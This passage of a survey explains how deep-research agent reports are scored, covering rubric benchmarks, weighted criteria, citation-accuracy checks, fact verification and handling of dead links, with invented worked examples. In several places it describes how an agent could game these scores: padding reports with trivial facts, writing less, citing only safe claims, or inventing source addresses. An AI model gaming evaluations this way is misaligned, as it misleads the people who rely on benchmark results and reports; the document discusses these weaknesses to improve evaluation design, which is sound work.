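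1. It divides the weight for the task among four qualities: comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability. It repeats this several times, and a program averages the weights.
2. It writes criteria for each quality and gives each criterion a weight.
3. It reads the agent's report alongside a reference report and marks both on every criterion.
4. A program works out a weighted total for each report and calculates the score:

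score = 100 × agent's total / (agent's total + reference's total)

*Orchestrating Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG* (2026) gives the weights for one task, a market analysis of business-planning software. Comprehensiveness gets 35% of the weight, insight 30%, instructions 20% and readability 15%. Here are those weights with invented marks out of 10:

| Quality | Weight | Agent's mark | Reference's mark |
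|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| Following instructions | 0.20 | 8 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 6.4 | 7.7 |

The agent scores 100 × 6.4 / 14.1, or about 45. A report exactly as good as the reference would score 50, and one with full marks would score only 56.5.

RACE scores therefore look closer together than the judge's marks. In early 2025, Google's agent scored 48.9 and Perplexity's scored 42.3, which means the judge gave them roughly 96% and 73% of the marks it gave the reference reports. Google's agent also wrote the reference reports, so it isn't surprising that it scored close to 50.

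Du and colleagues added the reference because judges tended to give uniformly high marks to reports they read in isolation. They tested the method on 50 Chinese tasks by counting how often it ranked a pair of reports in the same order as human experts did. The full method agreed with the experts 71.3% of the time. Agreement fell to 66.6% without the reference and to 68.3% with the same criteria for every task. Removing the weights lowered it only to 71.1%, so the custom weighting seems to be the least useful part of the method.

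*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a RACE evaluation from September 2026 that still used the reference reports from April 2025, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Newer agents can beat these old references. One report in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) scores 55.3, which means it earned about 24% more marks than the reference. As more agents pass 50, their scores bunch together below the ceiling. Scores from 2025 and 2026 also aren't comparable if the judge has changed, even though the references are the same.

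In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that language models write both the criteria and the reference reports. This could make the scoring circular, with one model giving high scores to what another tends to write. The risk is smaller than it would be if the reference were an answer key, because RACE's criteria come from the task and an agent doesn't lose marks just because its report differs from the reference. But no person checks that the criteria are the right ones.

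### Marking a report against a list

Without a reference, the calculation is simpler. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIFESEARCH*, wrote 203 tasks in Chinese and English about everyday life and office work, along with 4,014 criteria. Each criterion has a weight between 0 and 1, and the judge marks it as passed or failed:

score for a task = sum of the weights of the passed criteria / sum of the weights of all the criteria

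The benchmark score is the average over all tasks, so a task with 30 criteria counts no more than one with 10.

To see how this works, take a short invented report on school phone bans in two imaginary countries:

> Norland has banned phones in schools since August 2024, and Sudria since January 2026. A study of 90 schools in Norland found that exam results rose slightly after the ban. Other countries should follow their example.

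| Criterion | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Names both countries with a national ban in force on 1 March 2026 | 1.0 | Pass |
| Gives the month in which each ban began | 0.8 | Pass |
| Says that exam results rose by 2%, give or take half a point | 0.8 | Fail |
| Mentions a limitation of the study | 0.5 | Fail |
| Covers effects on bullying | 0.5 | Fail |
| Addresses both the laws and their effects | 0.4 | Pass |

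The weights add up to 4.0, and the passed criteria account for 2.2 of that, so the report scores 55%. Without weights it would score 50%, because it passed three of the six criteria.

The report's last sentence is its worst, because one study with a small effect doesn't justify such a broad recommendation. No criterion on the list covers it, so the report loses no marks. Some benchmarks therefore add negative criteria, which subtract marks. If "recommends a ban without adequate evidence" had a weight of −0.6, the report would score (2.2 − 0.6) / 4.0, or 40%.

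### Who writes the criteria

ResearchRubrics has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, all written by people without help from a language model. One person wrote each task and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The work took more than 2,800 hours. Sharma and colleagues use "experts" to mean people with a strong background in science or engineering who are good at designing tasks. These people knew the subjects they worked on but weren't necessarily specialists in them, so a historian might have chosen different criteria for the history tasks.

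The weights run from −5 to +5, and a weight of 4 or 5 in either direction marks a criterion as mandatory. Many criteria cover things the user didn't ask for but would want, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. The judge can give half credit, which raised the score of Google's agent from 61.5% to 67.7% but didn't change the ranking of the three agents tested. Two papers that report "compliance" with the same criteria can therefore differ by several points just because one allows half credit.

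*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, starts from questions that people asked the company's research agent. A language model removes personal details and makes the questions more specific and demanding. The benchmark has 100 tasks and 3,934 criteria, about half of which check facts. Twenty-six people, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, developed the criteria, using a language model to help draft them.

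Perplexity's agent then attempted each task. If it scored above 90%, as it did on about 45% of the tasks, the criteria went back for revision. The original questions also came from users who seemed unhappy with Perplexity's answers. Both steps should make the benchmark harder for Perplexity's agent in particular, though it still came first.

DRACO has 415 negative criteria, with penalties of up to 500 points for dangerous medical advice. Suppose a report passes 35 criteria worth 10 points each but gives one piece of advice that incurs the full penalty. Its total is 350 − 500 = −150, which DRACO raises to zero. That seems right for a medical report, where many correct facts can't make up for one harmful instruction. DRACO also gives an unweighted pass rate, in which avoiding an error counts as a pass, so an empty report would have a pass rate of about 11%.

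Several of the people who designed RACE also worked on *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), which uses articles by human experts as references instead of reports by AI agents. A language model extracted 9,430 criteria for 132 tasks from these articles, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria. Agents are not supposed to use the original article, and citing it brings a mark of −1.

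| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Average per task | Origin of the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 | 26 | People with a science or engineering background |
| DRACO | 100 | 3,934 | 39 | Specialists working with a language model |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 132 | 9,430 | 71 | Articles by experts, through a language model and human review |
| LifeSearch | 203 | 4,014 | 20 | Trained annotators, with finance specialists for some tasks |

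Taking criteria from one expert's article ties them to real research, but another expert might have covered different topics. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 3,079 Chinese financial reports. The study grouped reports of the same type, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and used language models to collect the questions that analysts kept asking, such as what advantage a company has over its rivals and whether it can last.

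A typical report covered only about half of the questions for its type. Scoring ten agents on only the questions found in a single expert's report raised completeness scores by 10.5 points. The new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.60 with the original, which means about 9 of the 45 pairs of agents switched order.

This is a strong reason not to rely on one expert, at least in finance. It doesn't directly show that DeepResearch Bench II's rankings are wrong, because the researchers removed questions from a finished list instead of building a new list from each report. Financial analysts may also disagree more about what to cover than, say, people who write medical reviews.

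### A different method for each quality

Yes-or-no criteria work well for checking whether a report mentions bullying, but a quality like "analyses the evidence well" is harder to reduce to a list. Wang and colleagues therefore use several methods in DeepEval, the marking suite for LiveResearchBench. They first tried having a judge give each quality a single mark, for example from 0 to 10, but its marks agreed with people's less than 60% of the time. Once the judge had assessed a report favourably, it rarely checked closely for mistakes.

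| Quality | How DeepEval marks it |
|---|---|
| Presentation | Ten yes-or-no questions, the same for every task |
| Coverage | A separate yes-or-no checklist for each task |
| Consistency | The judge looks for contradictions, and each one lowers the score from 100 |
| Claims linked to citations | The judge looks for claims without a proper citation, and each one lowers the score from 100 |
| Depth of analysis | The judge compares the report with one from a baseline agent |
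| Accuracy of citations | A judge with web access opens the cited pages |

To score depth, two judges each give both reports 1 to 5 points on five aspects, such as whether the report explains causes and whether it criticises its evidence. They then score the reports again in the opposite order, because judges can favour whichever comes first. A program adds up the points and averages them across the judges. If the totals differ by no more than one point, the result is a tie. The published figure is the share of wins among comparisons that weren't ties.

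A win rate that excludes ties can exaggerate small differences. An agent that wins 10 comparisons, loses 5 and ties 85 has a win rate of 67%, even though most of its reports were about as deep as the baseline's. Readers need the number of ties to interpret the result.

Deducting marks for every problem can penalize long reports, because they make more claims and so have more opportunities to contradict themselves or leave out a citation. An agent could improve its score by writing less. The coverage checklist instead rewards reports that include more, which is one reason to read these scores separately. The paper's overall average leaves out both depth and citation accuracy, so an agent can lead on that average without producing the best analysis.

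### Criteria made by machine

Writing criteria by hand costs thousands of hours. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, tried to automate the work for 104 questions from users of a financial research service:

1. They collected reports on every question from ten commercial agents, 1,040 reports in all.
2. Language models read the reports and wrote 14,450 possible criteria.
3. Three LLM judges marked every report against the criteria for its question. A criterion survived only if the three agreed on all ten reports, which left 3,687.
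4. The team then dropped every criterion that all ten reports passed or all ten failed, which left 2,600.

Only 18% of the criteria remained, an average of 25 per question. Of the 1,087 criteria dropped in the last step, 1,056 were ones that every report passed. Removing them didn't change the ranking, but it widened the gap between the best and worst agents from 26 to 36 percentage points. A larger gap on this benchmark than on another may therefore reflect the choice of criteria more than differences between the agents.

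Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold" to mean that judges apply them consistently and that they separate the agents well, not that each one is correct. If nine agents repeat the same wrong figure and one doesn't, a criterion requiring that figure could pass both filters. A criterion for an important point that all ten agents missed can't survive the last step, so the first agent to include that point in future will get no credit for it.

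The filters may also favour simple checks. On repeated runs, one judge changed its verdict on 10% of the criteria about insight, compared with 7% of those about following instructions. A rule that keeps only criteria with unanimous verdicts will tend to remove those that require the most judgement.

Language models can also make good human-written criteria worse. When Sharma and colleagues had a model add detail to their criteria, agreement between the judge and people on reports by Google's agent fell from 0.76 to 0.56, measured by macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict). Adding a few short examples to the criteria had slightly improved agreement, so the longer wording probably changed the criteria's meaning.

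### Breadth and depth

A plain count of passed criteria can't tell a report that touches on many subjects from one that explores a few thoroughly. Huang and colleagues designed DRBench Pro to separate the two. They built its tasks from Wikipedia:

1. They chose two articles in each of 24 subjects, such as those on the Cray-1 supercomputer and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis.
2. They followed links from each article up to three steps away. Claude Opus 4.8 chose which links to keep, up to 50 from the first article and five from each later one. The result is a tree with about 1,500 links.
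3. Claude picked three groups of ten branches from each tree. A branch starts with one link from the first article and contains everything beyond it, and it stands for one direction of research.
4. For each group, Claude wrote a broad research question and one criterion per link. The criterion is whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects.

This produced 144 cases with an average of 306 criteria each. The agent sees only the question.

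The scoring starts at the ends of the branches and works inwards. Let x be 1 if the report passes the criterion for a link and 0 if it doesn't. At the end of a branch, breadth and depth both equal x. For any other link:

breadth = 0.6x + 0.4 × (average breadth of the links one step further out)

depth = 0.25x + 0.75 × d × c

Here d is a weighted average of the depths one step further out. The deepest counts most, the next counts half as much, and so on. The factor c is 1 if the report passes the current link and 0.75 if it doesn't, so failing a link lowers the credit for everything beyond it.

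Breadth for the whole case is the unweighted average over all the branches. Depth uses the same weighted average as d, so a report can score well on depth by following a few directions a long way. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, √(breadth × depth), which is low if either one is low.

Suppose a small invented tree about phone bans has four branches: laws, exam results, bullying and enforcement. Each is a chain of three links. The one on exam results runs from the general subject to the main study, and then to that study's findings for weaker pupils. There are 12 criteria in total, and each of these reports passes four:

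- **Report A** covers the first link of all four chains.
- **Report B** covers the whole chain on exam results and the first link on laws.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Breadth of each chain | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1, 0.6, 0, 0 |
| Breadth overall | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Depth of each chain | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0.25, 0, 0 |
| Depth overall | 0.25 | 0.60 |
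| Geometric mean | 0.39 | 0.49 |

Report B's overall depth is (1 + 0.5 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.60. Simply counting the criteria passed would give both reports 33%. A third report that mentioned only the last link of each chain would also pass four criteria but score 0.23 overall, because it would skip the steps leading to those details.

Whether B is better than A depends on the reader, and someone new to the subject might prefer A. Huang and colleagues tested their formula against three experts' ratings of 72 reports. Within each case, the overall score had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ratings of quality, compared with 0.60 for a plain count. The structure seems to capture something that experts value, though the comparison covers only 12 cases.

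The formula also makes the scores easy to misread as the share of expected facts that a report covers. In a typical case with 310 criteria, ten are for the first links of the ten branches. A report that passed only those ten, or 3% of the criteria, would have a breadth of 0.60 and a depth of 0.25, for an overall score of 39%. Four of the 16 agents tested had a lower average score than that.

About 80% of the criteria concern links three steps away from the original article. Some of these may not interest the person who asked the question, and a good editor might leave them out. The choice of links also depends on Claude, and another Claude model came first on the benchmark. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the tasks with a model from a different company, Kimi K2.6, and retested four agents on ten cases. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over the next agent fell from 5.6 points to 2.6.

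### What a list leaves out

An agent gets no credit for a true and useful finding that isn't on the list, such as a third country with a phone ban. The agent may even lose marks if the list includes a criterion that only two countries have one.

One remedy is to write criteria that allow different answers. LifeSearch's criteria for recommendation tasks check whether the suggestions meet the user's conditions, so several choices can pass. Another is to collect criteria from many experts, as in RubricAtlas. A third is to add the agents' correct but unexpected claims to the list, as in LiveDRBench. Comparing whole reports, as DeepEval does for depth, can reward an unexpected finding without a new criterion, if the judge recognises its value.

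Criteria also go out of date, and the most precise ones do so soonest. Checklists that leave out figures, like those in LiveResearchBench, last longer but can't be used to catch a wrong number. LifeSearch's criteria include dates, units and acceptable margins so that the judge doesn't need to search the web. About 40% of them specify a number, an event or a named document. A criterion that includes a date is fair only if the question specifies the same date.

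RubricAtlas avoids this problem by leaving specific companies and dates out of its criteria. One criterion is whether a report compares the company with named rivals on the same measures. This criterion will still make sense in ten years, but it doesn't test whether the comparison is correct. RubricAtlas scores the soundness of the arguments separately and doesn't check the facts, so a complete report could still contain serious errors.

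Negative criteria can catch some errors and irrelevant material. RubricAtlas also uses them to penalize shortcuts. For example, a report that compares a company with the industry average instead of with named rivals gets zero for that part of the analysis. But the people or models writing negative criteria have to foresee mistakes, just as they have to foresee useful findings when writing positive ones, so a report can still contain a false statement that no criterion covers.

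Longer reports often score higher. ResearchRubrics found a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for Google's and OpenAI's agents. It notes that a longer report may simply contain more of what the criteria require, but that its data can't rule out a bias towards length.

Two other studies suggest that longer answers score higher mostly because of their content. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one family of models wrote answers more than twice as long as another's, and their average scores were nearly equal (0.868 and 0.875). These answers were only a few hundred characters long, so the result may not apply to reports of many pages. In the RubricAtlas experiments, which used full reports, Wang and colleagues found that padding some reports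 did not detectably raise their scores, while deleting relevant passages lowered the scores for the affected analyses.

Besides padding a report with words that add nothing, an agent can include hundreds of true but unimportant facts so that some might match the criteria. If the criteria only award points, this can raise the score but never lower it, even though the reader has to search through the extra material. The incentive is greatest when a benchmark has hundreds of hidden criteria per task.

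A negative criterion for irrelevant material helps, but the judge has to decide how much is too much. A length cap is simpler to enforce and forces the agent to choose what matters most, but it has to suit the number of criteria. With a limit of 1,200 words and 306 criteria, an agent would have fewer than four words for each, so no report could come close to full marks. Benchmark makers who set a cap should therefore also limit the criteria to the points a reader would miss most if they were left out, or give those points much more weight.

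## How are a report's citations checked?

In most benchmarks, an LLM judge reads each cited page and decides whether the page supports the claim that cites it. The score depends on how the checker splits the report into claims, which claims it counts and which version of the page the judge reads. A perfect score doesn't prove that the report is true, because a page can support a false claim.

### From a report to a verdict

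The usual procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the report into claims.
2. It pairs each claim with the page or pages cited for it.
3. A program fetches the text of those pages.
4. An LLM judge compares the claim with the text and decides whether the page supports it.
5. A program counts the verdicts.

How a checker splits a sentence into claims can change the result. Suppose a report contains the sentence "Sudria banned phones in January 2026, and bullying there has since fallen by a third". The only link goes to a ministry page that gives the date but doesn't mention bullying. If the checker treats the sentence as one claim, the citation fails. If it splits the sentence in two, the claim about the ban passes and the claim about bullying fails. The checker also has to replace "there" with "in Sudria" so that the second claim identifies the country when judged on its own.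 Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) warn in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that inaccurate or incomplete claims undermine any fact-check that relies on them.

Pairing claims with sources can also go wrong, because writers often cite a source once and then draw on it for several sentences. A checker that looks only for a link beside each claim would treat the later sentences as uncited. When a claim has no citation of its own, *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks, searches earlier in the text for a source.

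Some claims are only partly supported by their sources. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each claim-source pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. If six of ten pairs score 1, three score 0 and one scores −1, the average is 0.5. A yes-or-no judge would count between 60% and 90% of the same pairs as supported, depending on how it treated the three partial cases.

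A claim may also need several pages to support it. For example, "Norland acted before Sudria" might cite one page about each country, and neither page alone supports the comparison. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), the judge therefore assesses the cited pages both separately and together.

### Three things to count

Three measures are common:

- Citation accuracy is the share of cited claims that the cited page supports.
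- Citation coverage is the share of all claims that carry a citation.
- The number of supported citations is a plain count.

Here are three invented reports, with one citation per cited claim:

| | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Claims with a citation | 10 | 36 | 160 |
| Supported citations | 9 | 24 | 96 |
| Citation accuracy | 90% | 67% | 60% |
| Citation coverage | 25% | 90% | 80% |
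| Share of all claims with a supporting citation | 23% | 60% | 48% |

Report A has the best accuracy, but a reader can't trace three-quarters of it to a source. Report C has by far the most supported citations because it is five times as long, but it also has 64 faulty ones. An agent can raise its accuracy by citing only its safest claims, and can raise its number of supported citations by writing more. The measure in the last row is harder to game because it penalises both missing and faulty citations.

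Papers use different names for these measures. *ResearcherBench* (2025) calls citation accuracy "faithfulness" and coverage "groundedness". The last row of the table is close to what Liu and colleagues called citation recall in 2023. *CHATREPORT* (2023) defines citation recall as the share of statements worth verifying that their citations fully support. Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences from AI search engines, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

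None of these measures shows how long a person would need to check the report. A link to a 300-page document may fully support a claim but take an hour to verify. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this effort directly, along with whether a report discloses conflicts in its evidence.

### FACT: accuracy and quantity

Du and colleagues' citation check for DeepResearch Bench, called FACT, measures citation accuracy and the number of supported citations. A language model extracts each statement that cites a web address and keeps only one when several statements cite the same address for the same fact. A service then converts the current page to text, and the model judges whether or not it supports the statement.

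The two measures ranked the systems of early 2025 very differently:

| System | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Google's Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4% | 8.4 |

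Dividing the number of supported citations by the accuracy gives a rough total of 137 citations in a typical Google report, about 25 of them unsupported. A typical Perplexity Deep Research report had about 35, of which three or four were unsupported. Someone collecting leads might prefer Google's reports, while someone who planned to copy figures into a briefing without checking them would be safer with Perplexity's.

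FACT does not measure coverage, so it does not penalise an agent for uncited statements. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out two further weaknesses. Redundant or poor sources can raise the number of supported citations without making the report more informative. Because the judge considers one citation at a time, it may also mark a claim that combines several sources as unsupported. The same paper notes that DeepResearch Bench II dropped FACT in favour of measuring how many of the relevant facts a report contains. The new measure avoids both problems, but it does not test whether each link leads to the right evidence.

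### DeepTRACE: every statement against every source

A judge that reads only the page cited for a claim can't tell an invented claim from a true one with the wrong link. Narayanan Venkit and Laban (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, separate the two by comparing each statement with all the sources the report lists. They build one grid of which statements cite which sources, and another of which sources support which statements. This invented example combines the two grids:

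| Statement | Ministry page | Study | News article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland's ban began in August 2024 | Cited, supports | – | Cited, supports |
| Exam results rose slightly | – | Supports, not cited | Cited, doesn't support |
| Bullying fell | – | Cited, doesn't support | – |

Two of the four citations are sound, so citation accuracy is 50%. The statement about exams has the wrong link, but the right source is in the list, so an editor could fix it quickly. Nothing in the list supports the statement about bullying, so one of the three statements is unsupported.

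The grids also measure thoroughness. The report has citations for two of the three places where a source supports a statement. The grids can also expose padding, because the study and either of the other two sources are enough to support everything that the three support together.

Narayanan Venkit and Laban found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. Deep research modes could be very thorough and were less overconfident than ordinary AI search. But many of their statements were still not supported by their own sources, and they gave one-sided answers to debated questions. An answer can be one-sided even when every citation is accurate, for example if the agent cites only the studies that favour phone bans.

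### Mind2Web 2: a separate judge for each task

DeepTRACE and FACT work on any report with links. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) instead has a judging program written for each of its 130 tasks, so it can check both whether the sources support the answer and whether the answer meets the user's requirements.

One task is to choose five pieces of furniture from IKEA within a budget. The requirements form a tree, with yes-or-no checks at the ends of the branches. For each check, a tool called the Extractor finds the relevant names, prices and links in the answer. Another tool, the Verifier, compares them with the text and a screenshot of the cited page.

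Some checks are critical, which means that failing one fails the whole branch above it. The score of any point in the tree follows three rules:

- If any critical check directly below it falls short of full marks, the score is 0.
- If all the critical checks pass, the score is the average of the non-critical parts.
- If there are only critical checks and all pass, the score is 1.

Suppose four of the five pieces of furniture pass every check, but the page cited for the wardrobe doesn't confirm one of its required features. The wardrobe scores 0 and the others score 1, so the task scores 0.8. If the five pieces together exceed the budget, the task scores 0, even if every piece passes its own checks. Some checks run in order, because there's no point in checking the first author's email address if the agent found the wrong research paper.

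This is closer to how a user would judge the answer than counting sound citations. If a user needs a wardrobe that fits a particular space, well-cited details about one that doesn't fit are of little use. When the benchmark appeared, OpenAI's Deep Research was the best of the ten systems tested, reaching 50% to 70% of human performance in half the time.

The benchmark took at least 1,000 hours to build, or nearly eight hours per task. The trees have 50 points on average and as many as 603. Language models drafted the judging programs, but people then had to correct them. This is too much work for a single question from a user.

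### CLAIMPROBE: what a stable rubric score can hide

A rubric might have a criterion for the date of Norland's ban and another for the effect on exam results. A report could pass both with each fact linked to the wrong page. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, designed an audit called CLAIMPROBE to catch such faults. It splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence that the agent retrieved, using four measures:

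- Hallucination concerns claims that the retrieved evidence doesn't bear out, such as a fall in bullying that no page mentions.
- Misattribution concerns claims credited to the wrong source.
- Citation hygiene concerns how well the report handles its citations, for example whether claims that need a source have one.
- Necessary-fact recall is the share of the facts needed for a good answer that reach the report.

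Wu found that strong systems left out key evidence and misattributed claims even when their rubric scores stayed stable. Someone choosing between two versions of an agent by rubric scores alone could therefore pick the less accurate one.

Other experiments also found that rubrics can miss false facts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) made a corrupted copy of each of 750 reports by replacing three to five facts with plausible false ones. Rubrics written from the question alone failed to score the original above the corrupted copy in 13.2% of cases, compared with 6.1% for rubrics built from specific evidence. In a medical example from *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a generic rubric scored the hallucinated answer above the correct one in 16.4% of the easier pairs and gave both the same score in another 15.7%.

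*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* reports a similar result. When DeepResearch Bench's prompts were rewritten to require stricter sourcing, RACE quality scores hardly changed, but citation accuracy fell for most systems.

Wu then replaced only the part of the agent that writes the report. The new part, CLAIMWRITER, extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the question, and drafts each section from claims still linked to their sources. In three existing research systems, it reduced hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 and raised necessary-fact recall by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, while overall report quality stayed largely the same. If 20% of a report's claims had been hallucinated before the change, about 4% to 8% would be afterward.

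Since the search and the reading stayed the same, many of the original errors must have come from the writing. This is useful to developers, who might otherwise have worked on a better search tool. However, Wu designed both the audit and the writer, and both work with individual claims, so the improvement would be more convincing if specialists from another team had compared whole reports with their sources.

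Errors also arise when one part of an agent passes notes to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a sentence that put PwC's $1 billion investment in AI at roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The cited page didn't contain the percentage, which came from two other documents the agent had read but not cited. In another case, the agent that assembled the report paraphrased a note about a Berkshire Hathaway shareholder letter and dropped the citation.

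Reading more pages may make such mistakes more common. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant and whether those pages supported the claims. For the strongest models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of the claims matched the source. When two leading models made 150 tool calls instead of 2, their factual accuracy fell by about 42% on average. The other two scores held steady, so checking only the links and the relevance of the pages would have missed the decline.

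### Support and truth

All these checks compare a claim with a source. If a newspaper misprints the start of Sudria's ban as January 2025 and an agent copies the mistake, the citation is accurate and the claim is false. The PwC percentage, on the other hand, may well be right even though the cited page doesn't contain it.

An agent that faithfully cites a misleading document would do well on citation accuracy, even if the document led it to a false conclusion. This matters most when someone has planted the error, and the risk of false conclusions is in the title of *Is Deep Research Reliable?: Misleading Knowledge Induces False Conclusions* (2026).

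*DeepResearchEval* (2026) checks whether a report's statements are true by searching the web again. Its fact-checking agent divides the report into short passages and picks out checkable statements about numbers, dates, places, people and events, whether or not they have a citation. It then labels each statement right, wrong or unknown based on the evidence it finds. In one report, it found a false claim that training the model DeepSeek-V3 took 2,788 million hours of GPU time, a thousand times the 2.788 million given in the original paper.

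The score is the number of right statements divided by the number checked. An unknown lowers the score as much as an error, which penalizes reports about obscure subjects. If 70 statements are right, 5 wrong and 25 unknown, the report scores 70%, although 93% of the statements that could be judged were right. Publishing the counts of right, wrong and unknown statements would avoid this ambiguity.

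A second search can also repeat the first one's mistake if the highest-ranking page contains the misprint. The people who supply the reference verdicts may make mistakes too. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found in *DeepFact* that unassisted specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of claims with known answers.

For every claim, *CompareDR* (2026) separately judges whether the original citation supports it and whether it is true given all the evidence. A new source can establish that a claim is true, but it doesn't change the verdict on the original citation. Separate verdicts seem best because the faults need different repairs. A true claim with a bad citation needs a new link, while a false claim with a good citation needs a correction and perhaps a better source.

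### Weak, copied and outdated sources

A simple count gives a link to a law the same value as a link to a forum post about it, so some benchmarks score the sources themselves. *DEER* measures how reliable and how varied a report's references are. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the lawyers who wrote the questions listed the authorities that a correct answer must cite, so citing a blog post that accurately summarises a judgment is not enough. This method is stricter, but it works only where experts can agree in advance on the right sources.

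Variety is difficult to measure because one source can appear at many URLs. If a ministry's press release claims that bullying has fallen and five newspapers reprint it, a report can cite six pages for the claim. FACT would count six supported citations, since it merges duplicates only when they share a URL. The claim would look widely supported to a reader, though all six pages rest on one statement from the ministry, which has an interest in the policy's success.

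A checker could compare the pages' text to find reprints of a press release, but an article that rewords the release is harder to spot. The checker would have to trace the claim back to whoever first made it and count all the articles that repeat it as one source. For the effect on exam results, for example, the number of separate studies matters more than the number of articles about them.

A source can also go out of date. A 2024 list of countries without a phone ban would support the claim that Sudria has none, even if Sudria has since introduced one, so the claim would pass any check of whether its source supports it. But age alone is a poor test of whether a source still holds. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model for legal and other professional work, notes that a very old precedent may still bind a court while a newer one has been overruled.

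The checker therefore has to identify the date a claim refers to. "Sudria had no ban in 2024" is still true, and the old list is good evidence for it. RubricAtlas, by Wang and colleagues, requires information to have been valid at the research cutoff, but its judge has no web access, so it can catch an outdated fact only from the report's own text or common knowledge. An active search like DeepResearchEval's is better suited to finding the new law.

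### The page as it was or as it is

Judges can read a saved copy of the page from the day of the run, or they can fetch the current version. Suppose a report cites a ministry page for the claim that a ban began in January 2026:

| Page when the agent read it | Page at marking | Verdict from the saved copy | Verdict from the current page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives January 2026 | Unchanged | Supported | Supported |
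| Gives January 2026 | Ministry has removed the date | Supported | Not supported |
| Gives no date | Ministry has added January 2026 | Not supported | Supported |
| Gives January 2026 | Deleted | Supported | Can't be checked |

Checking citations against the saved copy shows whether the agent represented its evidence correctly. This is the right choice for comparing agents, since no agent controls what a ministry does afterwards. In the third row, an agent that made up the date would get credit for it if the citation were checked against the current page.

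Checking a citation against the current page shows whether a reader who follows the link today will find support for the claim. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the report's support has disappeared, like the loss over 30 days in EverydayBench. Old support isn't always worth restoring, though. If the ministry removed the date because it was wrong, the report should remove the claim too.

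A saved copy may differ from the page the agent read. If a commercial product doesn't provide a record of the pages it read, testers have to save the cited ones themselves, and a site may serve a different version in their country or show them a login page. Links between claims and sources are also useful when a report needs corrections. When Wu changed some of the sources, CLAIMWRITER carried the new facts into the revised report more often than the other updating methods did, and at lower cost.

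### Pages that won't open

Suppose a report has 100 citations. The judge finds that 72 pages support the claims that cite them and 8 don't. The other 20 pages fail to load. Counting those 20 as unsupported gives an accuracy of 72%. Leaving them out gives 72/80, or 90%.

Benchmarks differ in how they treat a cited link that doesn't work. *ReportBench* (2025) counts it as a mismatch, partly to penalise invented addresses. *CompareDR* has a separate verdict for insufficient material and an explicit rule that a failed download doesn't contradict the claim. *Legal Research Bench* is the strictest and marks the entire answer wrong if a single address is invalid.

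Failing an answer for a single invalid citation makes sense in law, where an invented case can do real damage. But the checker needs a reliable way to tell an invented page from a temporary fault. If each of 20 genuine links had a 2% chance of failing to load, and the checker treated every failure as an invalid citation, about a third of perfect answers would fail.

Automatic checkers aren't yet good at telling invented sources from real ones they can't find. In *YouRA* (2026), which tested AI systems that write scientific papers, a program flagged 62 citations as nonexistent, but people confirmed only 32 of them. Ignoring citations that fail a check would also be a mistake, because invented references are common. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that nearly 147,000 of those from 2025 didn't exist. If a benchmark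 excluded every dead link, an agent that invented addresses would have its worst citations left out of its score.

A checker should therefore try a failed page again later, from another network, and then look for it in a web archive. If there is good evidence that the page never existed, the citation should count as wrong. If the page exists but blocks automated readers, a person can open it. The checker should count any citations still unresolved separately and give the score as a range. In the example, the range would run from 72%, if none of the missing pages supported their claims, to 92%, if all of them did.

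## How far can automated judges be trusted?

Wang and colleagues asked a language model to mark reports from 1 to 5 for LiveResearchBench, and its marks agreed with people's less than half the time. When they used DeepEval's narrower checks with two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreement rose to 82.0% for spotting contradictions, 87.1% for citation accuracy, 92.5% for depth and 100% for coverage.

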